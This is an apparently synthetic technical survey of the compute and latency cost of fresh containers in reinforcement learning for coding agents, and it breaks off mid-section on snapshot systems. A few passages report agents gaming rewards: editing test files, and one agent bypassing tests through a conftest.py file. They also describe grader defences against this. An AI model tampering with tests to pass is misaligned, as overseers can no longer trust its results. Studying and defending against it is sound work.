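# The compute and latency cost of fresh containers in reinforcement learning for coding agents

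## Why does each rollout need fresh containers?

Reinforcement learning for coding agents trains a language model by having it attempt real programming tasks, typically bug reports from open-source projects. The model reads and edits files, runs commands and looks at the output. When it stops, a program runs the project's tests. If they pass, the attempt earns a reward, and the training algorithm makes the behaviour that led to the reward more likely. A training run repeats this process many thousands of times.

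Each attempt needs an environment with the right version of the project and its dependencies installed, and nothing that happens in one attempt may affect another. Training systems therefore start a new container, an isolated set of processes with its own file system, for each attempt. Many systems then start another new container to run the tests. Creating and running these containers takes time, disk space and processor cores, and far more expensive GPUs may sit idle while a container starts.

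### Policy, rollout, learner and group

The *policy* here always means the current version of the model being trained, since its weights change during training. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at one task, from the first prompt to the reward. A *trajectory* is the record of a rollout, with all the text, commands and outputs, and trajectories are the training data. The *learner* is the set of GPUs, with their software, that updates the policy, and each update is a learner step. Other GPUs usually generate the rollouts.

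Software engineering rollouts are long. Most earlier reinforcement learning for language models used tasks such as mathematics problems, where the model answers once and a checker compares the answer with the right one. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts such tasks with software engineering, where the agent acts, sees the result, and acts again. NVIDIA's *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)* recipe allows up to 200 turns. An edit made at turn 12 must still be there at turn 90, so the environment has to keep its state throughout, including the long stretches when the model is composing its next command.

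The training algorithm in most of the systems discussed here is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or a variant of it. The policy attempts the same task several times, and these attempts form a *group*. If the group has G members with rewards r₁ to r_G, member i gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The learner raises the probability of what the model wrote in a trajectory if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Suppose a group has eight trajectories and the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing. If two pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the passing trajectories get an advantage of roughly +1.73 and the failing ones −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

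The learner can't use a trajectory's reward on its own, so a trajectory that has passed its tests must wait until enough of its group has been graded. These don't have to be all the original members, because a trainer can replace an attempt whose grading broke down. In a group of eight, one slow grading can delay seven finished trajectories.

### Containers and task images

A container has its own files and processes but shares the host machine's operating-system kernel, which makes it lighter than a virtual machine. It starts from an image, which is a stored file system. For a coding task, the *task image* holds the repository, its dependencies and the tools. Docker is the most common software for building and running containers. Most of this work follows SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. SWE-bench builds its images in layers, with language support at the bottom and repository-specific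 dependencies above, so many tasks can share the lower layers.

A *sandbox* is any isolated environment where model-written commands run, whether a container, a small virtual machine or something lighter. Kubernetes, a widely used cluster manager, starts containers in units called *pods*, and in this setting one pod usually holds one sandbox.

If the rollouts in a group shared a container, they would overwrite each other's edits. They also need the same starting point, or the differences between their rewards would partly reflect where each one began. Agents also do damage, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning for coding agents, warns that an agent free to run shell commands will try dangerous ones. It describes a set-up in which each task instance runs in its own Docker container with the network switched off.

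A used container is hard to clean completely. The commands git reset and git clean restore the repository's files, but in *Sandman*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw test runs also change installed packages, system and home directories, environment variables, the time zone and the set of running processes. Starting a new container from the image removes all these changes without anyone having to identify them.

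### One episode from request to reward

A SWE-bench-style task consists of an issue, the repository at a *base commit* (the state before a human developer fixed the issue), a task image and a set of tests. The tests come from the developer's fix, and Epoch AI explains that the agent's code must pass the same tests that validated it. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) defines two lists of these tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and must pass after the fix. Pass-to-pass tests already pass and must keep passing, which catches a fix that breaks something else.

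With a separate container for grading, an episode then goes like this.

1. The trainer requests a sandbox, and a *rollout container* starts from the task image. The time from the request until a usable sandbox arrives, queueing included, is the *acquisition*.
2. The policy writes a command, the command runs in the container, and the output goes back to the policy. This repeats until the agent submits its work or runs out of turns or time.
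3. The trainer extracts a patch, meaning the difference between the files as the agent left them and the base commit.
4. A *grading container* starts from the same task image. The agent has never touched it.
5. The grader applies the patch and puts the official test files in place, so the agent's own edits to those files do not count.
6. Both lists of tests run. In the usual binary scheme the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.
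7. The reward joins the trajectory on its way to the learner, and the trainer releases the containers.

Uncommitted edits in some task images complicate step 3. These edits end up in the patch alongside the agent's work, and the patch may then fail to apply in the grading container, where the same edits already exist. Amazon's grader handles this by reverting the image's edits and trying again. Yan and colleagues found that 165 of the 640 gradings in a short check run needed this retry.

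Trainers also release the rollout container at different times. Amazon's current trainer keeps it until grading ends, so each rollout holds two containers while its tests run. An earlier version deleted the rollout container before grading began.

### What the grading container protects

The agent controls its environment for dozens or hundreds of turns, often with administrator rights. If the tests run in that same environment, changes the agent made outside the patch could affect the results, because a test result depends on much more than the patch's code. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* lists the image, the software that resolves dependencies, the network, and the limits on processor, memory and time as other factors.

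An agent can make test results misleading without intending to cheat. If it upgrades a library while debugging and doesn't restore the old version, the tests can pass against a version the project does not use. If it leaves a server running on a port the tests need, a correct fix can fail. It may also discover that changing a test file or setting makes failures go away, and training then rewards it for doing so. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a training system for coding agents, withholds the tests until grading and reverts any changes to test paths because agents repeatedly edited test files.

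A new container discards whatever is not in the patch, but an agent can still tamper with the tests through the patch itself. One of Amazon's earlier agents bypassed the tests using a file named conftest.py, which pytest, Python's usual test runner, loads automatically. A fresh container alone would not have stopped this, since the file could be part of the patch, so Amazon's trainer now leaves test-configuration files out when it extracts the patch. *FrogNano* (2026), which trains a small coding model, takes a similar approach. Its grader overwrites the test files it knows about, so edits to those are harmless, but edits to other test files can still change the score.

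A grader that has no network access and only the packages that the human-written fix needed can reject a correct solution. If the solution needs a different version of some package, it does not build, and the grader marks it wrong.

### Grading where the agent worked

The main argument for using a single container is that it saves time. *Scaling Code-Repair Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Neema and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers at the chip company Cerebras adapted OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, for training. The original design generated the patch in one container and evaluated it in another. For each container, it loaded an image of about 8 GB from disk, initialised the container, set up the repository, did the work and tore everything down. This duplication added about three minutes per task instance, which the engineers considered untenable for thousands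 of rollouts per training iteration. They instead kept one container running from the first edit to the last test. By their own account, this removed about 95% of the overhead in their system. Three minutes is slow compared with Amazon's measurements, where the median start times are in seconds.

NVIDIA's training environment for coding tasks uses a separate container for grading, but one of NVIDIA's evaluation tools, according to its documentation, runs the tests in the same sandbox that the agent modified.

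Grading in the agent's container requires cleaning that a new container would make unnecessary. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, shows how much cleaning this can involve. It stops any processes the agent left running, ignores instruction files the agent left in the workspace, and isolates the grading tools from the workspace. It treats the repository's git configuration as untrusted because it could hide an edit. It also compares the grader program's hash with the published release and records signs of tampering, such as altered system packages or a reward file that already exists. These measures are sensible, but they only cover problems that someone anticipated.

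Whether the two-container design is better depends on how often leftover state would change a verdict, compared with how much compute and time the extra start takes. The documentation for two-container systems mostly doesn't report how often this would happen. A rare wrong verdict is a small error in a benchmark score. It seems more worrying in training, because an agent that finds a way to pass without fixing anything is rewarded for it and will do it more.

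### Five training systems

NVIDIA's *SWE RL Case Study* (2026) describes the coding environment in NeMo Gym, the company's library of training environments. NVIDIA chose Apptainer as the container software because it was the only option that would run inside the containers its clusters already used. The agent program runs inside the task's container, and after the trajectory finishes, the final tests run in another instance of the same container. Early experiments used 16 tasks per step with 32 rollouts each, which meant running 512 task instances at once, with roughly one processor core for each. NVIDIA wants to reach 256 tasks with 16 rollouts each, or 4,096 rollouts per step.

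PSRL's *SWE Agentic RL* is a smaller and more readable example, a published recipe built on the compact agent mini-SWE-agent. It follows the seven steps above closely and uses Docker for both containers. It can reject patches that break its rules before running any tests, and it offers partial credit as well as the binary reward. Command outputs stay in the training data so that the context is complete, but a mask of zeros excludes them from training, so the model trains only on words it wrote. AReaL, another open training system, likewise requests a task sandbox and a grading sandbox for each rollout from a separate service.

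The largest set of measurements comes from Sandman, the service that creates sandboxes for Amazon's training runs on a shared Kubernetes cluster. Yan and colleagues built and operate Sandman, so they are reporting on their own system, though they include many of their own failures. Between 3 and 17 October 2026, Sandman created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs of coding agents. Most runs used four groups of eight rollouts per learner step, or 32 graded rollouts per update.

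Of the 3.13 million containers, about 1.24 million were for rollouts and 1.89 million, or 60%, were for grading. Grading used more because a trajectory could use two grading containers. In the 640-grading check run, which graded each rollout once, the total was 1,281 containers, or almost exactly two per rollout. According to the paper, Sandman's main components will be open-sourced, but as of early December 2026 there seems to be no public release.

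Together AI's earlier *DeepSWE* (2025) run, a collaboration with the Agentica research team, made container scale a visible problem in open work. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 4,500 tasks for six days on 64 H100 GPUs. Each iteration made eight attempts at each of 64 tasks, starting 512 Docker containers in parallel. Other experiments running at the same time brought the total into the thousands, and the Docker daemon, the background service that handles every container request, crashed. The team moved to Kubernetes, which could spread the containers over many machines, and copied the task images onto local disks in advance.

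DeepSWE does not appear to use a separate container for grading. Together AI describes the tests as running on top of the model's modified code, and the public code is consistent with this. The training framework, rLLM, wraps a single environment around each rollout. That environment comes from *R2E-Gym*, by Jain, Singh and colleagues, whose usage example runs the agent and then calls the reward function on the same runtime object. Each iteration therefore probably needed only 512 containers. Adding a grading container for each rollout would have raised that to 1,024 at the same batch size. For its published benchmark scores, however, the team moved the patches to the official SWE-bench code.

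### What one rollout has to wait for

Leaving aside the time the model spends generating text and the agent's commands spend running, the delay that containers and grading add to a rollout is a plain sum:

added delay = rollout acquisition + patch transfer + wait in the grading queue + grading acquisition + test run

The queue term covers only the time before the request for a grading container, because the acquisition term already includes any queueing after it. Grading in the agent's own container removes the need to transfer the patch or acquire a grading container, but the tests still have to run, which can take many minutes on a large project.

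How much of this sum delays the learner depends on whether training is synchronous or asynchronous. In synchronous training, the policy generates a whole batch of rollouts, and the learner waits for every grade before updating the policy. The next batch starts only after that update, so the slowest rollout holds up the whole batch. In asynchronous training, which NeMo Gym, PSRL and Amazon all use for their coding agents, the learner trains on each group once it has been graded, while other rollouts continue. The policy can therefore change during a rollout. A trajectory's *staleness* is the number of updates between the policy version that generated it and the version that trains on it.

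Asynchronous training can hide a delay completely if the learner has other groups to work on in the meantime. A delay directly holds up the learner only when it is on the *critical path*, the chain of waits that determines when the learner can start its next step. If a container start on that path takes ten seconds, the next step starts ten seconds later. A delay elsewhere doesn't immediately affect the learner, but the waiting rollout still occupies one of a limited number of slots, which delays the next rollout that needs it.

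## How long does a new container take to become usable?

On a quiet cluster, a new container is usually ready in about one to four seconds if the machine that will run it already has the task image. If the machine has to download several gigabytes first, startup typically takes fifteen to twenty seconds, and minutes in the worst cases. These times are for a *cold start*, where the system starts a container with no prepared copy waiting.

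### The steps of a cold start

A cold start in a Kubernetes cluster goes roughly like this. The order of the middle steps comes from *Pod Conditions*, a page of the official Kubernetes documentation, and the last few steps come from Amazon's Sandman.

1. The trainer asks the cluster's API server for a pod, naming the task image and the processor cores and memory it needs.
2. The API server runs admission checks. Some of these are webhooks, separate services that can change the request or refuse it.
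3. The scheduler picks a machine, or *node*, with enough free cores and memory.
4. The kubelet, the Kubernetes agent on that node, accepts the pod and mounts its storage. The container runtime sets up an isolated environment for the pod, and a network plugin gives it an address.
5. Init containers run, if the pod has any. These do set-up work and must finish before the main container starts.
6. If the node lacks the task image, it downloads the missing layers from a registry and unpacks them onto its disk. This is the *image pull*.
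7. The runtime creates the container. The kernel sets up namespaces, which give the container's processes their own view of the file system and of other processes, and applies the limits on cores and memory.
8. A small command server starts inside the container. The agent will run commands and edit files through it. Sandman's server, execd, needs only bash and Python 3, so it works in unmodified task images.
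9. The kubelet repeats a readiness check until it succeeds, then marks the pod Ready. Sandman also contacts the command server itself before it hands over the sandbox.
10. The agent's first command runs.

Only the image pull depends heavily on image size, and the node downloads just the data it is missing, which can be far less than the full image when tasks share layers.

How long most of the other steps take depends on load, because every job on the cluster shares the same API server, webhooks, scheduler and pool of addresses. In one of Amazon's tests, Yan and colleagues started thousands of tiny containers from a 43 MB image that the nodes already had. The median pod was Ready within 5 to 7 seconds, but in the worst batch the slowest 1% took 102 seconds or more. Many pods initially failed to get an address during that period. Kubernetes starts pulling an image only after the network is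 set up, so a pod can't download its image while it waits for an address.

The time the kernel takes in step 7 depends on how many sandboxes the same machine is starting. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), which replaces containers with something lighter, found that creating namespaces and mounts and starting processes still added noticeable overhead. Running many of these operations in parallel made each one slower.

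The readiness check also adds a delay. Sandman's first check runs one second after the container starts, and later checks follow every two seconds. A command server that becomes ready just after a failed check can therefore go unused for almost two seconds.

A Ready pod may also be slow to reach. Sandman gave every sandbox a Kubernetes Service, a stable network name whose routes the cluster has to program, until Amazon dropped the Services. On pods that were already running, the median time from request to first successful command was 2.3 seconds through a Service and 0.05 seconds through the pod's own address.

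Platforms that don't use Kubernetes for this follow much the same sequence. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek's platform, in which an identity service authorises the request and a placement engine samples a few suitable machines and picks the least loaded. That machine checks its own capacity and may still reject the request. If it accepts, it prepares storage, applies the network rules and launches the sandbox, where a proxy passes commands to shell sessions.

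### Pulling the image, and what remains without it

*Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed the parts of a container start with nothing cached. The machine fetched an image with three Python packages (pandas, PyTorch and NLTK) over a 1-gigabit-per-second link, and the sandbox was ready to run code after 17.4 seconds. Downloading and extracting the layer with the packages took 15.0 seconds, while starting the container and importing the packages took 2.1.

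Yan and colleagues at Amazon measured a larger sample from coding tasks, using grading containers whose images ranged from 1.3 to 8.4 GB compressed. Median creation time was 17.4 seconds for the 422 pods whose node had to pull the image and 4.1 seconds for the 230 pods whose node already had it. The match with the Readie figure is a coincidence.

The pods were not assigned to cached and uncached nodes at random, so larger images or busier nodes could explain some of that gap, though they don't seem to explain much of it. Among pods with the same image, the median difference was 18.2 seconds across 39 images, ranging from 6 seconds for one image to 141 for another. Among pods on the same node, the difference was 14.1 seconds.

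The median of 17.4 seconds is probably too low for a truly cold node. A pod counted as "pulled" if the node lacked its image, even if the node already held many of the image's layers. The median also excludes 359 pods that had longer pulls but lacked grading records. The records don't separate downloading from unpacking, so they can't be used to decide between buying a faster network and buying faster disks.

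A container can be slow to start even when its image is already on the node, because set-up containers take time to run. Sandman can use two of them to install network guards, one blocking outgoing traffic and the other restricting access to the command server. Creating a single container took a median of 2.2 seconds without the guards and 3.7 seconds with both. The added delay seems reasonable, since another pod could alter files during grading if the command server were unprotected.

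*Firepool* (Goyal, Jha and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for avoiding slow pod starts, timed 88 GPU pods at LinkedIn. The median start took 22.1 seconds, even though the 12.2 GB image was already on the node. Init containers, which run set-up tasks before the main container starts, took a median of 14.0 seconds, including 5.0 seconds to fetch credentials. Scheduling and attaching the GPU took another 3.8 seconds. The total doesn't apply to coding sandboxes, which rarely need a GPU, but a company that requires similar init containers in every pod would see a similar delay from them.

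### The Rollout Infrastructure Tax

The studies so far each examine one way of running containers. Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared four kinds of infrastructure on the same workloads. All five authors work for Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes. They define the tax as the time that the execution system adds to a rollout:

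T = T_create + T_ready + (T_action,1 + … + T_action,S) + T_orchestration

S is the number of actions the agent takes. T_create is the time to provision the environment, and T_ready is the time from then until the first action can run. Each T_action is the time to run one command and return its output. T_orchestration is the delay added by the coordinating software. These terms can overlap in practice, since scheduling a pod could count as either creation or orchestration.

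The formula excludes model inference and reward computation, so it covers only the rollout container. A system that grades in a second container has to wait for that container to be created and become ready too.

The four kinds of infrastructure were a single container, a commercial hosted sandbox, a container managed by Kubernetes, and a cloud virtual machine. There were also three workloads:

- T0 runs a minimal command, so almost all of the time is start-up.
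- T1 inspects code in a small Python repository, attrs, that is already loaded.
- T2 clones attrs at a commit with a known bug, inspects the source, applies a patch and runs tests.

Each combination got 100 trials. The hosted sandbox started fastest, followed by the single container, Kubernetes, and the virtual machine. Cold-start times differed by a factor of up to 110, but on T2 the virtual machine took only about 1.9 times as long as the hosted sandbox.

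Most of that narrowing comes from adding the same work time to both totals. Suppose one system starts in 0.2 seconds and another in 22, a ratio of 110. If both then spend 24 seconds on the same work, the totals are 24.2 and 46 seconds, and the ratio is 1.9. The slower system still takes 21.8 seconds longer. (These numbers are invented to match the ratios.) By the paper's definition, timing ends when the first command can run, so the later work shouldn't affect the result. But the T2 figures presumably include at least the cloning, and perhaps the rest of the workload.

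The ranking deserves some scrutiny because of who produced it. The slow start of virtual machines is unsurprising. Kubernetes' position is less certain, because the study deliberately avoided image prefetching, dependency caches and scheduler tuning, and a serious training cluster would use at least some of these. The Kubernetes containers also had very consistent start times, while the hosted sandbox's varied more on light workloads. Graviet and colleagues treat the absolute times as specific to their configuration.

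The paper also reports tests with fixed sequences of 10, 50 and 150 actions. In longer sequences, start-up took a smaller share of the total time and commands took a larger one. At 150 actions, the fastest system took 23.4 seconds and the slowest took 42.5 seconds. The paper then projects this difference to a million trajectories.

### When slow commands cost more than a slow start

In Amazon's comparison of sandbox managers, Yan and colleagues tested Sandman against two open-source systems that also create Kubernetes pods, agent-sandbox and OpenSandbox. For 300 seconds, one client repeatedly created a sandbox, ran one command in it and deleted it. The median creation time was 1.45 seconds with agent-sandbox, 2.18 with Sandman (without network guards) and 2.46 with OpenSandbox.

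A second test measured the delay on each command after the first. It used the command "true", which does nothing, so almost all of the measured time is overhead. Over 30,720 calls per system, the median was 2.0 milliseconds for Sandman, 14.3 for agent-sandbox and 203.5 for OpenSandbox. Amazon's team says it spent more effort tuning Sandman than the others, so the other two might be faster with more tuning. Sandman lost the creation test, which is somewhat reassuring about the fairness of the comparison.

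Adding the creation time to the number of commands times the delay per command gives the following totals.

| System | 10 commands | 50 commands | 150 commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent-sandbox | 1.6 s | 2.2 s | 3.6 s |
| Sandman | 2.2 s | 2.3 s | 2.5 s |
| OpenSandbox | 4.5 s | 12.6 s | 33.0 s |

With OpenSandbox, the accumulated command delay exceeds the start-up time by the 13th command. This takes 102 commands with agent-sandbox and about 1,090 with Sandman, which is more than most rollouts would use. Agent-sandbox starts faster than Sandman, but its total delay is lower only for the first 59 commands.

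Real rollouts fall around that crossover. In one *LEGO-RL* run, the average rollout grew from 47 turns to 83 as training progressed, so the better system early in the run might not be the better one at the end. The difference between these two systems is only about a second either way, which hardly matters in a rollout lasting many minutes. OpenSandbox's command delay matters more because it totals 30 seconds over 150 commands, which is longer than Amazon's median creation time with an image pull.

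The calculation is rough. The creation test used sandboxes with one core and 2 GiB of memory, while the command test used two cores, 8 GiB and real task images, with 1,024 sandboxes running. Neither test includes the time real commands take to run.

### Why published start-up times disagree

Published figures range from under a tenth of a second to well over a minute, partly because people stop timing at different points. The Kubernetes project's objective for pod start-up, as AWS reproduces it, excludes image pulls and init containers and stops when the containers are reported as started. Google Cloud's *Monitor startup latency metrics* counts from the pod's creation until it is Ready, including image pulls. The Kubernetes objective would exclude the 14 seconds LinkedIn's pods spend in init containers and the entire image pull in Amazon's 17-second starts.

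A sandbox isn't always usable as soon as it is created. CubeSandbox, which restores small virtual machines from snapshots, had the fastest creation time in Amazon's tests, at 0.08 seconds. But 123 of its 603 first commands failed and had to be retried. The retries succeeded within 0.33 seconds of creation. Yan and colleagues had switched off CubeSandbox's readiness check because it failed on their deployment, so these failures may not be typical of CubeSandbox when it is properly set up.

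A reported startup time can also leave out waiting that happens before the request is sent. Sandman's creation time begins when its client sends the API request, while acquisition time also includes any earlier wait in the client's own queue. In one batch of 1,000 sandboxes, the median time from submission to Ready was 56.2 seconds, and the median wait in the queue was 50 seconds.

Set-up time can vary more than thirtyfold within a single system, depending on whether the task image is already built. *LEGO-RL* measured a median of 1.04 seconds with a prebuilt image and 36.2 seconds when it had to build the environment during set-up. Its ordinary image pulls were also much faster than Amazon's, with a median of 2.66 seconds over 100 SWE-bench images. The pulls were fairly small, at about 216 MB of network traffic each (21.6 GB in total), which probably explains much of the difference, though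 the networks and disks also differed.

All of these times increase when many containers start at once. At LinkedIn, the time until a pod was Ready rose from 19.8 seconds for one pod to 47.5 seconds when eight started together on the same node. *SWE-MiniSandbox* also measured its container baseline of about 89 seconds while preparing many environments at once. When Huang and colleagues requested 8,192 containers across ten machines with full image pulls, the pulls delayed container creation for the first 20 minutes.

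Some slow starts in training are failures and retries. *RollArt* (2025), a training system run on more than 3,000 GPUs, had long initialisation failures in seven of 60 iterations. It was sensitive to failed image pulls and unstable networks. After its developers added an image cache, more than 99.99% of initialisations finished within a minute.

For training, the slowest set-ups are more informative than the median. Over 3,699 training rollouts in *LEGO-RL*, sandbox set-up took a median of 7.7 seconds and a mean of 21.6, but 10% of set-ups took at least 41.8 seconds and 1% took at least 275. The mean is 2.3% of the average rollout's duration. But LEGO-RL compares eight rollouts of each task, and if slow set-ups occur independently, 57% of those groups would contain at least one that took 41.8 seconds or more. A slow set-up delays the group only if the same rollout also finishes last.

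## How do image caching and snapshots shorten the start?

Pulling the image takes up most of a slow cold start, so the simplest remedy is to store the task image on the node beforehand. Whether a node can keep the images depends on how much disk space they need, which varies greatly between task collections. Snapshots can shorten the remaining few seconds by copying a sandbox that has already started.

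### One image per task, or shared images

Many task collections have a separate image for every task. *RepoForge* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a typical image size of 1.4 GB, so the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked subset of SWE-bench, need about 690 GB. SWE-Gym, an early set of training tasks, needs about 6 TB for 2,400 tasks.

Other collections need far less because many tasks share an image. SWE-smith plants many bugs in one working copy of each repository, so a single image can serve all of that repository's tasks. SWE-Mirror recreates issues from other projects in repositories that already have a working environment.

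| Collection | Tasks | Disk for images | Disk per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,400 | 6 TB | 2.5 GB |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 690 GB | 1.4 GB |
| RepoForge | 7,304 | 745 GB | 102 MB |
| SWE-smith | 50,000 | 295 GB | 6 MB |
| SWE-Mirror | 60,000 | 100 GB | 1.7 MB |

The totals are only roughly comparable, since some may be for compressed images and others for unpacked ones. But the top and bottom rows differ by more than a thousandfold per task, which is too much for differences in counting to explain.

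RepoForge takes its tasks from real commits, so their dependencies vary over a project's history. It looks for pairs of images with similar dependencies, tries running a task from one image in the other, and merges the two images if all the tests still pass. The 7,304 tasks share 937 images. RepoForge also builds on very small base images and leaves out compilers and packages that a task doesn't use.

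Separate images can share data because an image is a stack of layers. Each layer records the files that one build step added, changed or deleted, and its ID is a hash of its contents. If two images contain a layer with the same hash, the node downloads and stores that layer only once. But changing a single file changes the layer's hash, so the node has to download and store nearly identical layers separately.

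When a container starts, a Linux file system called overlayfs presents the image's stacked layers as a single directory tree, with an empty writable layer on top. The container reads from the shared image layers. The first time the container changes a file, overlayfs copies the file into the writable layer and makes the change there, a technique called *copy-on-write*. Eight rollouts of one task can therefore share one stored image, each using extra disk space only for its own changes.

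Layers also help when people update their tools. In DSec, DeepSeek's sandbox platform, an environment has a base image with the operating system, a workspace with the repository and its dependencies, and often a toolkit such as the agent program. Huang and colleagues store these parts separately and stack them when the container starts, which took a 30-line change to Docker's daemon. An updated toolkit then needs one new layer. If every image contained its own copy of the agent program, each update would mean rebuilding all of them, and DSec's containers used 11,266 base images and 102,171 workspaces in one week.

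A common alternative to ready-made layers is for every sandbox to unpack the workspace and tools from a compressed archive. In a test that replayed recorded commands instead of running a live model, the whole workload took 79 minutes with archives and 45 minutes with ready-made layers. Unpacking the archives also wrote about 5.5 times as much data to disk.

### When disk limits concurrency

Chen and colleagues estimate that each running container needs about 7 GB of disk space beyond the stored images, a figure they take from SkyRL, an open training framework. A modest batch of 16 tasks with 8 rollouts each needs 896 GB of this extra space and a little over 100 processor cores. In their training, disk space limited how many containers could run at once, which left cores idle. Running all 7,304 tasks at once, each with a separate image, would have taken around 61 TB.

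Seven gigabytes is a lot for a copy-on-write container, which should store only its changes to the image. The agent software may explain much of it. SkyRL's version of OpenHands builds a second image on top of each task image to include an internal server, and this adds 4 to 10 GB.

DeepSeek's measurements suggest that a container can need much less disk space. Huang and colleagues started 8,192 containers on ten nodes, with all the images already on local disks, and each node wrote about 600 GB over the whole run. That is roughly 0.7 GB per container, including data the containers later overwrote or deleted. The workloads differ, but a team that runs out of disk space should probably check what its agent framework adds to the image before buying more drives.

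### Preloading and placement

DeepSWE preloaded images onto the nodes' local NVMe drives (fast solid-state disks), so containers started without any network transfer. But with this approach, every node that might run any task must store every image. Chen and colleagues put the disk requirement of rLLM, the framework DeepSWE used, at roughly 6 TB, so ten such nodes would store 60 TB.

Amazon gets much of the benefit without preloading. Sandman's nodes keep each task image they pull on local NVMe disks until space runs short. This works well for Amazon's runs because each used only 24 to 88 task images. In one campaign, about 80% of requests for an image came less than ten seconds after the previous request for it. Yan and colleagues also refer to images by digest, a hash of the contents, instead of by a tag such as "latest". The cluster checks the registry whenever a request uses a tag, because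 someone may have moved the tag to a newer image. With a digest, the node pulls the image only if it doesn't already have it, and the rollout and grading containers always start from identical files.

Local caches work badly for DeepSeek. The images and workspaces active in one week totaled more than 130 TB, while the machines in its container tests had 5.8 TB of local storage each. Within one job, a typical container image served only three containers. One unit of DSec has nearly 160 nodes, so the three would usually land on different nodes, each needing its own copy. Huang and colleagues point out that preloading moves the same data and fills the same disks, just earlier.

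When DeepSeek rents extra cloud machines for peak demand, it preloads only some of its image files. It copies 30 TB of deduplicated data, which covers the files that 70% of its container tasks use, to a shared file system in the cloud. Tasks that need other files stay on DeepSeek's own machines.

Another way to avoid a pull is to send each request to a node that already has its image. Kubernetes can favour such nodes, but by default each node reports at most 50 images to the scheduler, so the scheduler can miss a cached image. Amazon ran into a more serious problem when it concentrated requests on nodes with cached images. Each node keeps only a small reserve of network addresses, and bursts of new pods used up the reserve, so starts stalled even though other nodes had room. Sandman now uses Kubernetes to spread sandboxes across nodes, although this means some sandboxes have to wait for a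 pull.

### Reading images over the network

NVIDIA's coding environment uses Apptainer, which packs an entire image into one compressed, read-only file. Nodes can mount that file from shared storage, so there are no layers to download and unpack before the start. This is convenient on research clusters, which often have a shared file system and don't allow the Docker daemon. However, Apptainer flattens the layers, so two nearly identical images each take up their full size. Every node also reads from the same storage when many containers start at once.

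*Lazy loading* keeps the layers but starts the container before its data has arrived. The node mounts the image with little more than a list of files and their locations. When a process opens a file, the node fetches the parts it needs. The saving can be large because containers use little of their images. Huang and colleagues sampled images for five programming languages and found that containers read between 4.2% and 13.3% of the data. For example, the Python images were 6 GB, and containers read about 0.36 GB.

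DeepSeek's design follows from the strengths of 3FS, its shared file system, which handles large reads well and small scattered ones badly.

1. An offline step converts each image to EROFS, a compressed read-only format that allows random access. It also merges runs of small layers, since mounting many layers slows the start.
2. The node copies the file listing to its local disk, because looking up paths produces many tiny reads.
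3. The file contents stay on 3FS. When a process reads a file, the kernel fetches neighbouring blocks with it, which turns small requests into larger ones.
4. Everything the container writes goes to the node's local disk.

In the 8,192-container test, Huang and colleagues ran the same evaluation workload with lazy loading, with ordinary pulls, and with every image already local. Lazy loading finished in about 35 minutes, the same as fully local images, while ordinary pulls took more than 60. Each node wrote around 700 GB with lazy loading and more than 1,600 GB with ordinary pulls. DeepSeek measured its own system, but fully local images are a demanding baseline, and the times cover complete runs, so they include any delays from fetching files during the rollouts.

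This result would be harder to get without DeepSeek's storage system, 3FS, which runs on tens of servers, each with twenty 15 TB drives and two 400-gigabit network links. On a slower file system, an agent's first search through a repository could stall while the files arrive. A storage outage would also affect running containers, whereas a container with a complete local image could keep running.

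Sandman doesn't use lazy loading because every node would need another *snapshotter*, the component that assembles image layers for the container runtime. Sandman shares its cluster with other workloads and avoids installing its own privileged software on the nodes. Amazon also has less to gain from lazy loading than DeepSeek because each run uses at most 88 images, so later containers can reuse what the first one pulled.

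### How snapshots work

With the image in place, Amazon's grading containers still took a median of about four seconds to create. A snapshot can save some of that time by recording a sandbox once it is ready, so that new sandboxes can be copied from the record. The snapshot may include the files, the memory of running processes, or both.

File snapshots also use copy-on-write. The system makes the current writable layer read-only and puts a new, empty layer on top. No files need copying at that moment, and many sandboxes can share the read-only layer. DSec's pack_diff function, which works for microVMs and containers, saves the changes on a sandbox's disk so that new sandboxes can start from them. DeepSeek has agents set up training environments interactively and saves the results with pack_diff, so it doesn't need a separate process for building images.

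A file snapshot does not save running processes. CRIU, a Linux tool, can preserve them by writing their memory and open-file records to disk and rebuilding them later. The operating system's fork call instead duplicates a live process. It takes only milliseconds because it copies the tables that map the process's memory and leaves the memory shared until either process changes it. However, the original process has to stay in memory, and forking it is unsafe if it has live network connections or several active threads.

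Many hosted sandboxes are *microVMs*, small virtual machines with their own kernels. Fork doesn't work on a whole virtual machine because, as *Aquifer* (2026) explains, each new machine needs its own virtual processors, network interface and disks, along with kernel objects that machines can't share. Platforms therefore start one microVM as a template, save its memory and device state as a snapshot, and restore new machines from it. The restored machines don't need to boot their kernels or start their command servers.

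MicroVMs protect the host better than containers do, but they aren't available everywhere. On Amazon's cloud, they need either a whole physical machine or nested virtualization, which is one reason Sandman uses ordinary containers. MicroVMs also need more memory, because each guest may keep its own copy of image data that the host has already cached. In DeepSeek's tests, peak memory use fell by 40.2% when guests could map the host's copy directly.

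### DeltaBox, AgentENV and CubeSandbox

The fastest published restore times come from *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026), a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Huawei. It was motivated by tree search, where an agent tries one series of actions, returns to an earlier state and tries another. *DeltaBox* reports that one step of such a search changed on average 12.2% of process memory and about 0.005% of the files, so a full copy at every step would mostly duplicate unchanged data.

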